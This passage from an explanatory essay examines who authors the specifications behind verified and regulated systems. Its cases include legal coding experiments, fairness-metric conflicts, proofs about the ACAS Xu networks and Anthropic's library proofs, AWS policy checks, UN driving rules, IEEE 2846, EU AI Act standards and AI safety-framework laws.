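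In the mixed team that succeeded, the law student asked what each file of code did and eventually wrote the instructions as if–else statements, close to the form the program needed. The programmer asked questions about the court decisions that the law student read aloud. One team is not enough evidence to prove that these exchanges caused the success, but they are a plausible remedy for the breakdowns in the other five. The pair of computer scientists who succeeded had also argued about the law. One doubted the other's reading, looked up the statute and found an explanation by a consumer law organisation.

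Legal knowledge made a much bigger difference to the vague part of the excerpt. US courts use two main tests for undue hardship. The stricter one requires debtors to prove that they cannot maintain a "minimal" standard of living while repaying, that this is likely to last, and that they have tried in good faith to repay. The more lenient test lets the judge weigh all relevant circumstances.

None of the nine computer science teams used either test, although three came across the stricter one in their research. Six asked users whether repayment would cause them undue hardship. Two borrowed a definition from disability law, where the phrase concerns employers. The ninth left hardship out, so its tool treated every student loan as impossible to cancel.

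Five of the six mixed teams used the courts' tests but made them harsher, and the sixth told users to consult a lawyer. Many of the law students replaced the "minimal" standard of living with the federal poverty line, even though courts have cancelled the loans of people above it. One team asked whether users would be unable to afford "food, water, or minimal basic necessities", although judges have allowed debtors small comforts such as a television or a pet.

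Nothing suggests that these law students wanted to be hard on debtors. They believed a program needs sharp boundaries, and the strict versions were easier to write. A lender who wanted to collect more money might have written much the same rule. Someone who reads only the finished specification therefore can't tell whether it is harsh because of an author's interests or just because the author wanted tidy categories. A record of the alternatives the authors considered, and why they rejected them, would help.

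The participants' confidence in their tools was a poor guide to the tools' quality. Fifteen of the 19 computer scientists were willing to let court clerks use their tool to decide real cases, while none of the six law students were. The two computer scientists who had discussed the law at length with their partners also refused. Knowing the law seems to have made people more cautious even when it did not make their tool correct.

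The teams were small and all finished within four and a half hours, so established companies with more time may do better. Escher and colleagues compare the conditions to those of legal hackathons and non-profit projects. But the habits they observed come from professional training, which more time alone would not change. Burdon (2024) likewise finds that computational, legal and regulatory approaches to coding legal instruments lead to different interpretive choices. A regulator could therefore disagree with both the programmer and the lawyer about the same sentence.

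### Two fairness rules that cannot both hold

Sometimes authors can agree on every fact, write with perfect precision and still produce incompatible rules. Rules about fairness are the best-known example.

Suppose a welfare office uses a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, to flag claims for investigation. Groups A and B have each made 100 claims, and 50 of group A's and 20 of group B's are fraudulent. In both groups, the classifier has a recall of 0.8, meaning it flags 80 per cent of the fraudulent claims, and a precision of 0.8, meaning 80 per cent of the claims it flags are fraudulent.

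| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 50 | 20 |
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 40 | 16 |
| All claims flagged | 50 | 20 |
| Honest claims flagged | 10 | 4 |
| All honest claims | 50 | 80 |
| False-positive rate | 10/50 = 20% | 4/80 = 5% |

The false-positive rate is the share of honest claims that the classifier flags. The system passes if the specification requires equal precision in both groups, but fails if it requires equal false-positive rates, because an honest person in group A is four times as likely to face an investigation as one in group B.

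A better programmer could not remove this conflict without changing something else. Let p be the share of claims in a group that are fraudulent, r the recall and v the precision. Then among N claims:

1. The classifier correctly flags Npr claims.
2. These make up a share v of all flagged claims, so it flags Npr/v in total.
3. The difference, Npr(1 − v)/v, is the number of honest claims it flags.
4. There are N(1 − p) honest claims altogether. Dividing by this number gives the false-positive rate:

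FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × r

For group A this is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, and for group B it is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05. Alexandra Chouldechova published this identity in "Fair prediction with disparate impact" (2017). If p differs between two groups while r and v are the same, the false-positive rates must therefore differ too, unless the classifier flags nobody correctly or never flags an honest claim.

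The office could meet the second specification by raising group B's false-positive rate to 20 per cent. If it kept recall at 0.8, it would flag 16 honest claims there along with the 16 fraudulent ones, so half of the flags in group B would be wrong, compared with a fifth in group A. It could instead lower group A's false-positive rate to 5 per cent, but with recall still at 0.8 this would require a precision of about 94 per cent in that group, and the office may have no classifier that good.

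An investigator has reason to want equal precision, because a flag is then equally likely to be correct whichever group the claimant belongs to. An honest claimant cares more about the chance of being wrongly flagged. Both could understand the table completely and still ask for different specifications.

This conflict became public in 2016 over COMPAS, a score that US courts used to estimate how likely a defendant was to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica studied more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants not charged with a new crime within two years, COMPAS had rated about 45 per cent of Black defendants and 23 per cent of white defendants as higher risk. ProPublica called the score biased. Northpointe, the company that sold it, replied that a higher-risk rating was about equally accurate for both groups. In ProPublica's data, about 63 per cent of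 the Black defendants and 59 per cent of the white defendants with that rating reoffended.

Both sides had their arithmetic broadly right but disagreed about which measure a court should require. Because the recorded reoffending rate was about 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants, the false-positive rates could differ even though precision was roughly equal. A difference in recall widened the gap.

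Northpointe defended its product with a measure that the product passed, but that doesn't prove self-interest drove the choice, since a judge with nothing to sell might want the same measure. Using the data, which recorded new charges, to measure crime also required a domain assumption that charges are an unbiased stand-in for crime. They are biased if police watch one neighbourhood more closely than another, so someone who knew local policing might have challenged the assumption whatever fairness rule they preferred.

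Asking the public does not produce a single answer either. Harrison and colleagues (2020), in "An empirical study on the perceived fairness of realistic, imperfect machine learning models", asked 502 online workers to compare pairs of models for deciding on bail. On balance, the workers preferred equal false-positive rates to equal accuracy, but a sizeable number strongly favoured each side of every trade-off. Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in "Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness", found that people's choices best fitted another rule, demographic parity, which requires a system to flag the same share of each group. The welfare classifier would also fail that rule, because it flags 50 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B.

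The two studies offered people different options, which may explain part of the disagreement. Their participants also judged systems that would not be used on them. A defendant awaiting a bail decision, or someone attacked by a released defendant, might weigh the errors differently.

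## Specifications written by developers and domain experts

Developers often write the specification for their own system because they are trying to prove something about it. They know the system best but tend to leave out what it is for. Domain experts, such as nurses, pilots and spacecraft engineers, know the conditions it will operate in, though they tend not to mention exceptions that seem obvious to them.

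### Proving that a drone gets a warning

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system that tells a drone whether to turn when another aircraft is near. An early version stored its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which researchers replaced with 45 small neural networks that need less than three megabytes. Simulated flights cannot fully check these networks, because they test only some of the situations in which a network gives advice. Katz, Barrett and colleagues therefore built a solver that can prove statements about the networks (*Reluplex*, 2017). ACAS Xu has since become a standard example, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) still cites it as a sign that the method could work on real networks.

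Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft in feet (ρ), the direction in which it lies (θ) and the direction in which it is heading relative to the drone (ψ), both in radians, and the speeds of the drone and the other aircraft in feet per second (v₁ and v₂). It then scores five pieces of advice, "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. The lowest score wins. One of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues tested looks like this, where s is a score:

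1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v₁ ≥ 980, v₂ ≥ 960 ⟹ s(clear) > lowest s(turn)

If another aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost dead ahead, and the two are flying towards each other at high speed, the network must advise a turn. The solver proved this for 42 of the networks. The property excludes the other three, which apply when the previous advice was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will not come close in height for at least a minute.

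This guarantee is narrow. The aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they cover 1,800 feet in at most about 0.93 seconds. Even if the drone instantly began the strongest turn, three degrees per second, it would move only about 20 feet sideways before they met. The property therefore ensures that a warning is in force in the last second, but does not cover the ten seconds before that, when a turn would help more. Katz and colleagues do not claim to have proved that drones avoid collisions, and they suggest combining their solver with another method to find out whether following the advice prevents them.

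The solver's design explains much of the choice. These networks consist of simple units that pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. The solver searches for an input that breaks the property, and if it can rule out every such input, the property holds. With 300 units that can each be on or off, a naive search might have to check 2³⁰⁰ cases, so Reluplex saves time by splitting into cases only when it has to. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that this kind of solver needs both the network and the property as formulas in a theory such as linear arithmetic. Bounds on distances and scores are easy to write this way, but "the drone turns early enough" can be written as a formula only after somebody decides what counts as early enough and models how both aircraft move.

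Katz and colleagues chose the properties themselves. They were well qualified to do so, since two of them, Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer, had helped to develop the networks. But this gave the developers' side a lot of discretion. For example, one property required that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when a much slower aircraft is over ten miles away. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks tested. The paper reports that this was later judged acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice. An operator whose drone keeps turning away from a distant aircraft might not accept it. If a certificate listed only the properties that held, its readers would not learn of this decision.

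### Robustness without a domain expert

The ACAS Xu properties took some knowledge of aviation to write. Local robustness takes almost none, which probably helps to explain its popularity among researchers. A network is locally robust at an input x if small changes to x never change its answer:

for every x′: ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ δ ⟹ label(x′) = label(x)

The expression on the left is the largest change to any single input number, δ is the limit on that change, and the label is the network's answer. For ACAS Xu, the label is the advice with the lowest score. Since nothing in the formula is specific to aircraft, a researcher could use it on a network that reads X-rays without consulting a radiologist.

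Katz and colleagues tested one network from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, at five arbitrarily chosen input points. They varied δ, the maximum change allowed in each input, from 0.01 to 0.1. At three points the network's advice never changed. At another it stayed the same for a δ of 0.025 but could change at 0.05. They expect that people will have to set acceptable limits separately for different points. Setting those limits requires someone who knows how large a drone's sensor errors usually are.

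Local robustness requires only that the answer stays the same, so a network that classifies a malignant tumour as harmless at x and at every nearby point is robust there. Certifying robustness around five points also leaves all other inputs uncertified. Katz and colleagues tried a global version that covers all inputs, but could prove it only for small networks.

### The proofs for 123 libraries

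In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem applied verification to ordinary software on a far larger scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Lim and colleagues criticised this project for using test programs as specifications.

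The tests are fuzz tests from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for testing open-source software. A fuzz test is a small program that feeds a library vast numbers of generated inputs to see whether anything breaks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that each of 239 such programs exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that a programmer wrote into the code). The proofs assume a model of Linux on a RISC-V processor, with a single thread and a fixed amount of memory.

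Several parties therefore share authorship of the specification. Whoever wrote each fuzz test was trying to find bugs, and chose which functions to call and in what order. Anthropic and Theorem decided that these tests should count as specifications, and they chose the model of the machine. The process did not require anyone to ask the people whose software depends on the libraries what they needed.

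The guarantee is still valuable, since attackers often exploit memory errors, but it leaves out a good deal:

- A compression library that quietly returns the wrong file satisfies it, unless the test happens to check the contents.
- It does not cover functions, or sequences of calls, that the fuzz tests never use, such as the second read in Lim and colleagues' example.
- It does not cover larger inputs, programs with several threads or other kinds of processor.
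- Claude patched bugs along the way. Where it did, the proof concerns the patched code, which may differ from the copy a customer has installed.

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with logic bugs, which such proofs can easily miss. A logic bug is behaviour that conflicts with a program's implicit rules, and it rarely triggers the failures that automated tools detect. For example, a login library that accepts an expired password may exit normally. A proof can rule this out only if someone who knows the rule about expired passwords first writes it down.

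Published figures for the length of the proofs differ widely. Smith (2026) puts the number in the title, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, while Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, writes of "a billion lines of Rocq", the proof language. Neither number helps a buyer much, because a buyer needs to know how much a person has to read and trust. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, give both figures for their proofs about the messaging service Signal. The proofs are about 6.5 million lines long and rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model.

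### Do developers choose what is easy to prove?

Both cases support a common complaint that developers choose what to promise based on what they can prove. The ACAS Xu properties had to be ones a solver could handle, and the fuzz tests already existed. Developers who choose the properties also decide which failures count, and they often describe the result more broadly than the proof supports. In October 2025, for instance, Succinct Labs announced a project with Nethermind to "formally verify the correctness" of all the core components of its SP1 Hypercube system. Gunton later reviewed the work on an Ethereum Foundation website and found that it established strong security properties for certain parts, but also listed known limitations and some newly discovered gaps.

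Keles wants people to stop using the phrase "formally verified software" and instead name the properties they have verified. Keles also argues that correctness is harder to define in the layers of software closer to the user, just as a comfortable car seat is harder to specify than an engine. If that is right, developers' specifications will tend to cover the layers further from the user, even when nobody intends to mislead. A certificate will then contain precise statements about memory, messages and scores, but few about how the system affects people.

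Developers often have to write the specification because nobody else knows enough to do it. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives the example of a queue that several parts of a program use at once. Before proving anything about the queue, someone has to decide whether the computer can run out of memory, which operations can be interrupted, and whether items must leave in the order they arrived. A nurse or a regulator could not answer most of these questions.

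AI models don't reliably supply the answers either. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which researchers asked Claude to specify how a program called Etcd implements Raft, a published method for keeping computers in agreement. Claude essentially returned the specification from the original Raft paper, which passed every automatic check but had little to do with Etcd. Such specifications from leading models scored near 100 per cent for syntax but only about 46 per cent for matching the real code.

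Developers do not always choose the easy properties. Category Labs, which is verifying the Monad blockchain, began with the parts it considered most likely to cause serious trouble, including a mechanism that ensures accounts can still pay their fees, which matters directly to users. Chaudhuri and colleagues proved, among other things, that Signal's protocol authenticates the parties and has forward secrecy, meaning that someone who steals today's keys cannot read yesterday's messages. Cryptographers had spent decades turning such goals into exact definitions, which few other fields have ready to use.

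The defence is convincing for the specification, S, but weaker for the requirement, R. A developer can know how a queue works without knowing which patients should wait in it. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects AI to make it affordable to verify much more software. Cheaper proofs weaken the excuse that a more useful property was too hard to prove, so a buyer can reasonably ask for more than the properties a developer happens to have.

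Reporting failures is one sign of a careful developer. Katz and colleagues report which properties failed and which the solver could not settle in time, and they admit that rounding errors in the solver's arithmetic could make its results unsound. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic is publishing the specifications of programs it could not prove. But developers can overlook the software their proofs depend on. After ten AI agents built and proved a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, the blog kirancodes reported a memory bug in the unverified software underneath it.

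### What spacecraft engineers could have told the programmers

The best-known evidence for involving domain experts comes from NASA. Robyn Lutz studied software errors that testers had found in the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft during integration and system testing. Colyer (2017) recounts in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* that Lutz's 1993 paper classed 87 errors on Voyager and 122 on Galileo as safety-related because their effects could have been serious or catastrophic.

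Lutz found that these errors most commonly arose because the written requirements differed from what the spacecraft needed to work, or because people had misunderstood how the software connected with the rest of the spacecraft. As a hypothetical example, a document might require the software to shut down an instrument whenever its temperature reading jumps, even though the reading always jumps when a nearby thruster fires. A verifier would confirm that the software meets this requirement, but an engineer who had worked with the thruster would know that the requirement is wrong.

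Lutz did not compare specifications by different authors. NASA employed spacecraft engineers with the right knowledge, as Airbus employed pilots, but some of what they knew was missing from the specification. The testers found these errors before the spacecraft flew, which Colyer counts in the process's favour. So the study supports bringing experts and programmers together early, and also testing the assembled system, since some knowledge emerges only then.

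Lutz and Mikulski (2004), in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, object to the phrase "requirements elicitation" because it suggests that a good enough process could collect every requirement at the start. They write that in complicated systems such as spacecraft, people continue to discover requirements "into deployment and beyond". An expert who signs a specification may therefore not know what will turn out to be missing from it months later.

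### From a policy document to logic

Experts no longer need to write logic to be specification authors. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, offers a service called Automated Reasoning checks, which tests a chatbot's answers against an organisation's written policy. AWS's documentation describes roughly this workflow:

1. The expert uploads a policy document, such as a staff handbook, and describes the questions people will ask.
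2. A language model picks out the facts that matter, called variables, and drafts if–then rules that connect them.
3. The expert reviews the variables, with their descriptions in plain English, and the rules.
4. The expert tests the draft with sample questions and answers, or by judging whether situations that the software generates should be possible.
5. The expert corrects mistakes, saves a fixed version of the rules and connects it to the chatbot.
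6. When someone uses the chatbot, language models translate the question and answer into the variables. A solver then checks the answer against the rules.

The result is "valid" if the answer follows from the rules and the facts in the question, "invalid" if it contradicts them, and "satisfiable" if it is compatible with the rules but does not follow from them. The service can also report that it could not translate the text clearly.

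Imagine that a hospital uses this for a chatbot that answers nurses' questions. Its policy reads: "Call a doctor if oxygen is below 90 per cent, unless the patient has a lower target." The exception makes sense, because doctors often set a target of 88 to 92 per cent for people with certain lung diseases. The software drafts this rule:

(oxygen < 90 and no lower target) → call a doctor

A nurse asks about a patient with a lower oxygen target whose level has fallen to 80 per cent, and the chatbot replies that there is no need to call a doctor. The advice is dangerous, but the service would not mark it "invalid", because the rule requires nothing for patients with a lower target. The software translated the policy faithfully, but the policy's author had left out the instruction to call a doctor when a patient falls below their own target, since every nurse on the ward knows to do so.

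AWS advertises accuracy of up to 99 per cent for these checks. That figure measures whether the service judges answers correctly against the policy, not whether the policy is good. The fourth step is most likely to catch the omission, if the test cases include a patient with a lower target and very low oxygen. Checking whether experts understand the drafted formulas is a separate, harder problem.

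### Knowledge that experts cannot easily write down

The missing rule about lower targets is easy to state once somebody asks. Other knowledge is tacit, meaning that people use it but can't fully put it into words. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse before any reading changes. Many hospitals therefore let staff call an emergency team just because they are worried about a patient. A specification can include a similar rule, such as "when a nurse presses the concern button, the system alerts a doctor within ten seconds." This rule is easy to verify, but it leaves the difficult judgment to nurses, so the certificate depends on the domain assumption that they will notice trouble and feel free to press the button.

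ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has planned from early on to build interfaces that let domain experts create and edit world models and specifications. Of the tools in Ammann's thesis, those for elicitation and auditing seem most useful. An elicitation tool could show the nurse invented patients and record what the nurse says should happen to each. An auditing tool could search the draft for the patient at 80 per cent whom no rule covers. These tools are still research goals, and no tool can generate a question about a danger that is missing from both the expert's experience and the world model.

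Experts can also share a mistaken assumption. The ward system assumes that the sensor reading drops when the patient's oxygen does. Sjoding and colleagues (2020) compared readings from finger sensors with blood tests in "Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement". When the sensor showed 92 to 96 per cent, the true level was below 88 per cent in 11.7 per cent of the measurements from Black patients and 3.6 per cent of those from white patients. A second nurse who trusted the same sensors would probably not have noticed the mistake.

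At other times experts disagree, often more than they realise. *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) describes an insurance company that asked its underwriters to price the same cases independently. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10 per cent, but the typical difference was 55 per cent. A pricing rule written by one underwriter would have looked exact and authoritative, and a proof would have made it look more so. The simplest precaution is to have at least two experts answer the same cases before they see each other's answers. Where they differ, the specification should record each answer.

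### Questions for developers and experts

"Is this specification complete?" is a poor question, because an author who has forgotten something will sincerely answer yes. It is better to ask about particular failures, choices and cases. A buyer could ask a developer:

- Which properties did you try to prove and then drop, and who decided that this was acceptable?
- How could someone be harmed while every property on your list still holds?
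- If you reused existing tests as specifications, who wrote them, and for what purpose?
- Which version of the code does the proof cover, and what unverified software and hardware does it rely on?
- What would you have tried to prove if proofs cost nothing?

And a domain expert:

- When did you last break this rule for a good reason?
- What do new colleagues get wrong in their first month that the written policy wouldn't have told them?
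- Where does each number come from, and for whom is it the wrong number?
- Which of these assumptions fail at night, at weekends or when equipment breaks?
- Which of your colleagues would disagree with you, and about which case?

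## Specifications written by regulators and standards bodies

Most people who depend on an AI system never get to question its developer. A regulator can question the developer for them, and can also write the specification and require every company to follow it. Public bodies vary widely in how much of the specification they write. A UN regulation on automated driving contains a formula, the EU's AI Act leaves the details to standards committees, and laws in California and New York require developers to publish safety documents but let them choose most of the contents.

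### A formula in a UN regulation

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane-keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake on motorways at up to 130 kilometres per hour without help from the driver. One rule concerns cut-ins, when a slower car moves into the lane just ahead. The system must avoid a collision if

TTC > v / (2 × 6) + 0.35

Here v is the closing speed in metres per second, and TTC, the time to collision in seconds, is the gap between the cars divided by v. The rule applies these values at the moment when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 metres past the lane marking. Multiplying both sides by v turns the times into distances:

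gap > v²/12 + 0.35v

The gap shrinks by 0.35v during a 0.35-second delay before the automated car brakes, then by v²/12 while the car brakes at 6 metres per second squared until the speeds match.

Suppose the automated car is travelling at 108 kilometres per hour (30 metres per second) and the other car at 72 (20 metres per second). v is then 10, and the threshold is 10/12 + 0.35 = 1.18 seconds, or a gap of about 11.8 metres. A collision breaks the rule if the other car moves in with a gap of 12 metres, but not if the gap is 11 metres, although the system must still try to reduce the risk.

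The rule applies only if the other car keeps its speed and has been visibly moving sideways for at least 0.72 seconds. It therefore doesn't cover a driver who cuts in and then brakes for a queue. The formula also has no term for snow, on which few cars could brake as hard as it assumes, though a separate clause requires the system to adapt its speed to the weather. The drafters acknowledged that systems may not avoid every collision in other conditions. Because the text is public, critics can object to a particular number or assumption, which is much harder when a developer keeps its specification private.

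Industry groups as well as governments had input into the regulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 157*, an index of the drafting papers, lists submissions from January 2020. Japan proposed thresholds for the cut-in tests, Germany outlined test procedures, and CLEPA and OICA, which represent parts suppliers and car makers, commented on the proposed deceleration thresholds. The countries and other parties to the UN agreement make the final decision. When they amended the lane-change rules in 2025, all 37 present voted in favour, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025).

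The regulation also contains two mathematical models of a "competent and careful" driver, which help to decide whether a human could have prevented a crash. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested both on 38 near-crashes from a large US study of everyday driving. In each, a vehicle cut in and the driver behind braked in time. The researchers replaced that driver with each model in a simulation. The model that brakes at fixed thresholds generally reacted later than the humans and crashed three times. The model that brakes in proportion to the threat reacted much earlier, perhaps because small sideways movements triggered it.

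The three crashes do not show that the late-braking model is worse than people in general, because human drivers avoid a crash in every near-crash by definition, and the sample left out distracted drivers. But it is hard to see how two models that behave so differently can both define the same careful driver. Olleja and colleagues also point out that the regulation gives no source for the late-braking model's values. Some of the background for these values, which have the force of law in dozens of countries, is in a document from JAMA, the association of Japanese car makers.

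Regulators have chosen a different approach for fully driverless vehicles. On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted a new regulation for them. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes it as built around a safety case, a structured argument in which the manufacturer explains why its system is safe enough. Manufacturers also need audited safety management systems (UN News, 2026). According to session records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the new rules rely more on these documents and on monitoring vehicles in use than on strict pass/fail criteria. A companion proposal, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), would exempt lane-keeping systems approved under the new regulation from the old one, including its cut-in formula. The change is understandable, because a driverless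 taxi meets far more situations than anyone could write formulas for, but it returns much of the work of writing the specification to the manufacturer.

### How a developer's model became an industry standard

Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology, published its own definition of safe driving, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017). RSS is a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care not to harm others. No car can be guaranteed to avoid every accident, because others can drive into it, so RSS aims to guarantee that the car never causes one.

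Its best-known rule sets a safe distance d behind another car:

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

The speeds of the rear and front cars are v_r and v_f. The formula allows for the worst case, in which the front car brakes at B while the rear car accelerates at a for its whole response time ρ and then brakes at only b. If the result is negative, d is zero. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that a rear car which responds properly whenever the gap becomes unsafe never hits the car in front, as long as that car brakes no harder than B and doesn't reverse.

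The proof holds for any B, so somebody has to choose it. The table shows the effect of that choice when both cars travel at 30 metres per second, using illustrative values of 0.5 seconds for ρ, 2 metres per second squared for a, and 5 metres per second squared for b.

| Hardest braking assumed for the car in front (B) | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 36 m |
| 8 m/s² | 55 m |
| 10 m/s² | 66 m |
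| No limit | 111 m |

Assuming a low limit on how hard the car ahead can brake keeps traffic moving, but the proof then covers fewer real emergencies. With no limit, the rear car must assume that every car ahead could stop instantly, and traffic could not flow normally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concluded that regulators should set these values, because the values determine what drivers may assume about one another.

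Intel, which owned Mobileye, then took RSS to the IEEE, the standards body behind WPA2. Tom's Hardware's *IEEE to Develop Standard for AV Decision-Making Based on Mobileye RSS* reported that Intel offered RSS as the starting point for a new standard, IEEE 2846, and that Jack Weast, who worked for both companies, would lead the group developing it. About 30 organisations joined, with one vote each, according to Fierce Electronics' *New safety standard governs self-driving cars*.

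The standard they published in 2022 is more general than RSS. It lists the assumptions that a safety model must make about other road users in common situations. When a car is following another vehicle, for example, the model must assume some maximum braking rate for the vehicle in front. But slides from the working group, IEEE (2022), show these limits as symbols without values, and state that the standard sets no specific pass/fail criteria. The slides quote one value that a government had already set, in a German rule that lets a car assume vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 metres per second squared.

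The choice matters even more for pedestrians. A literature review that accompanied the standard found average speeds of about 1.5 metres per second at crossings, but a maximum of 12.4 for someone running across the road at an intersection. One developer might assume a limit of 2 and another 12, and both could cite IEEE 2846. A later guide, IEEE 3321, describes how to choose and justify such values but does not set them. According to the IEEE working group's web page, *WG*, the standard also leaves out errors in perception and prediction and does not guarantee the safety of the overall system.

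By May 2026 the group had eight active voting members: Aurora, Denso, Fortellix, Qualcomm, Nvidia, Uber, Waymo and Zoox (IEEE, 2026). Regulators sometimes attend as observers. These companies have the data and the engineers to describe how people move in traffic, but no organisation of pedestrians or cyclists votes on what a car may assume about them. The group has presented its work to the UN's vehicle regulators and to US and Chinese officials, who could supply the missing numbers. Where they don't, the developer chooses them, much as it would without the standard.

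### Harmonised standards under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets requirements in general terms. A high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, must have an appropriate level of accuracy, but the Act doesn't define "appropriate". The European Commission has asked two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to work out the details in "harmonised standards". Once the Commission publishes a reference to such a standard in the EU's *Official Journal*, companies that follow it gain a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities must presume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. Companies may demonstrate compliance in another way, but most will probably prefer the presumption.

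The joint committee JTC 21 writes the AI standards. National standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR, send experts to it and vote. European organisations that represent consumers, trade unions and small businesses can take part but cannot vote.

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) warned in "Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act" that the real rule-making would arguably happen in standards bodies, which had little experience of fundamental rights. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, later reported in *Bias baked in* (2025) that more than half of JTC 21's 143 members worked for companies or consultancies and fewer than one in ten came from civil society.

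Defenders of the system reply that the people who build AI know what engineers can measure and test. They add that anyone can apply to join through a national body, that the committee works by consensus, and that the Commission assesses a standard before giving it legal effect. These are real safeguards, and a headcount is a poor measure of influence because companies often disagree with one another. But attending meetings for years is expensive, and a large company can afford to send an employee far more easily than a patients' group can.

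Outsiders also have difficulty following the work. In November 2026 Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission for more transparency in how the organisations develop the AI standards, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Finished standards are usually for sale. However, in a 2024 case about toys and other products, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that an overriding public interest justified disclosing the ones at issue.

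CEN and CENELEC missed the original April 2025 target for the standards, and the EU has since postponed the rules that the standards support. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that Regulation 2026/1744 postponed the deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. High-risk systems built into regulated products have until August 2028. The Act should take full effect in 2028, seven years after the Commission proposed it, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026.

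### Laws that require a safety document

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced AI models to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act will impose a similar duty from 1 January 2027 on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Both laws define the catastrophes they address, roughly as incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars in damage. SB 53 also lists topics the framework must cover, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose such a risk, but it lets the developer set those thresholds.

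California's legislature has written part of the requirement, but the developer writes most of the specification. The state can fine a company that breaks its own framework. This gives a cautious company a reason to promise less, because a strict threshold is easier to break than a vague one.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared the leading companies' frameworks in July 2026. They found that companies had set their thresholds in an ad hoc way, with limited justification, and that the thresholds differed substantially in scope, precision and even the kinds of risk they covered. For cyberattacks, the versions they compared said the following:

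- Google DeepMind's threshold depends on the outcome. A model crosses it by giving enough help with major attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale".
- OpenAI's "High" threshold depends on ability. A model crosses it if, for example, it can automate whole attacks against reasonably well-defended targets.
- Anthropic had no threshold. An earlier version had left it undecided, and the February 2026 version dropped the category, though the company continued to test for such abilities.

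The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. Outsiders often cannot check whether it has crossed either threshold, because companies tend to rely on their own private tests.

Anterola and colleagues propose translating such thresholds into expected harm, E = N × P × h, where N is the number of attempted attacks a year, P the chance that one succeeds and h the average damage when it does. Suppose criminals attempt a certain kind of attack 1,000 times a year, 2 per cent of the attempts succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is then $20 million a year. If an AI model raised the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3 per cent, expected harm would rise to $45 million, $25 million more than without the model.

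This would make the companies' promises comparable, but the inputs are very uncertain. Anterola and colleagues use one estimate that cybercrime causes between $100 billion and $1 trillion in damage worldwide each year. They call their own values illustrative, and they found too little evidence to propose a number for biological weapons. Somebody would still have to decide whether an extra $25 million a year is tolerable, because the equation doesn't determine what level is acceptable.

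Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI companies have taken over the decision of how much risk to accept, which belongs to democratic institutions. They cite Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered the analysis of technological risk. Starr held that in a democracy, technologists should only measure the risk, and others should decide how much of it to accept. But Starr, who had worked on commercial reactors at the company Atomics International, did suggest a limit for nuclear power of 100 deaths a year per million people. So even in the history that Khlaaf and Myers West hold up as a model, someone from the industry proposed a number. Public bodies could accept, change or reject that number, which is the important difference from the situation they criticize in AI.

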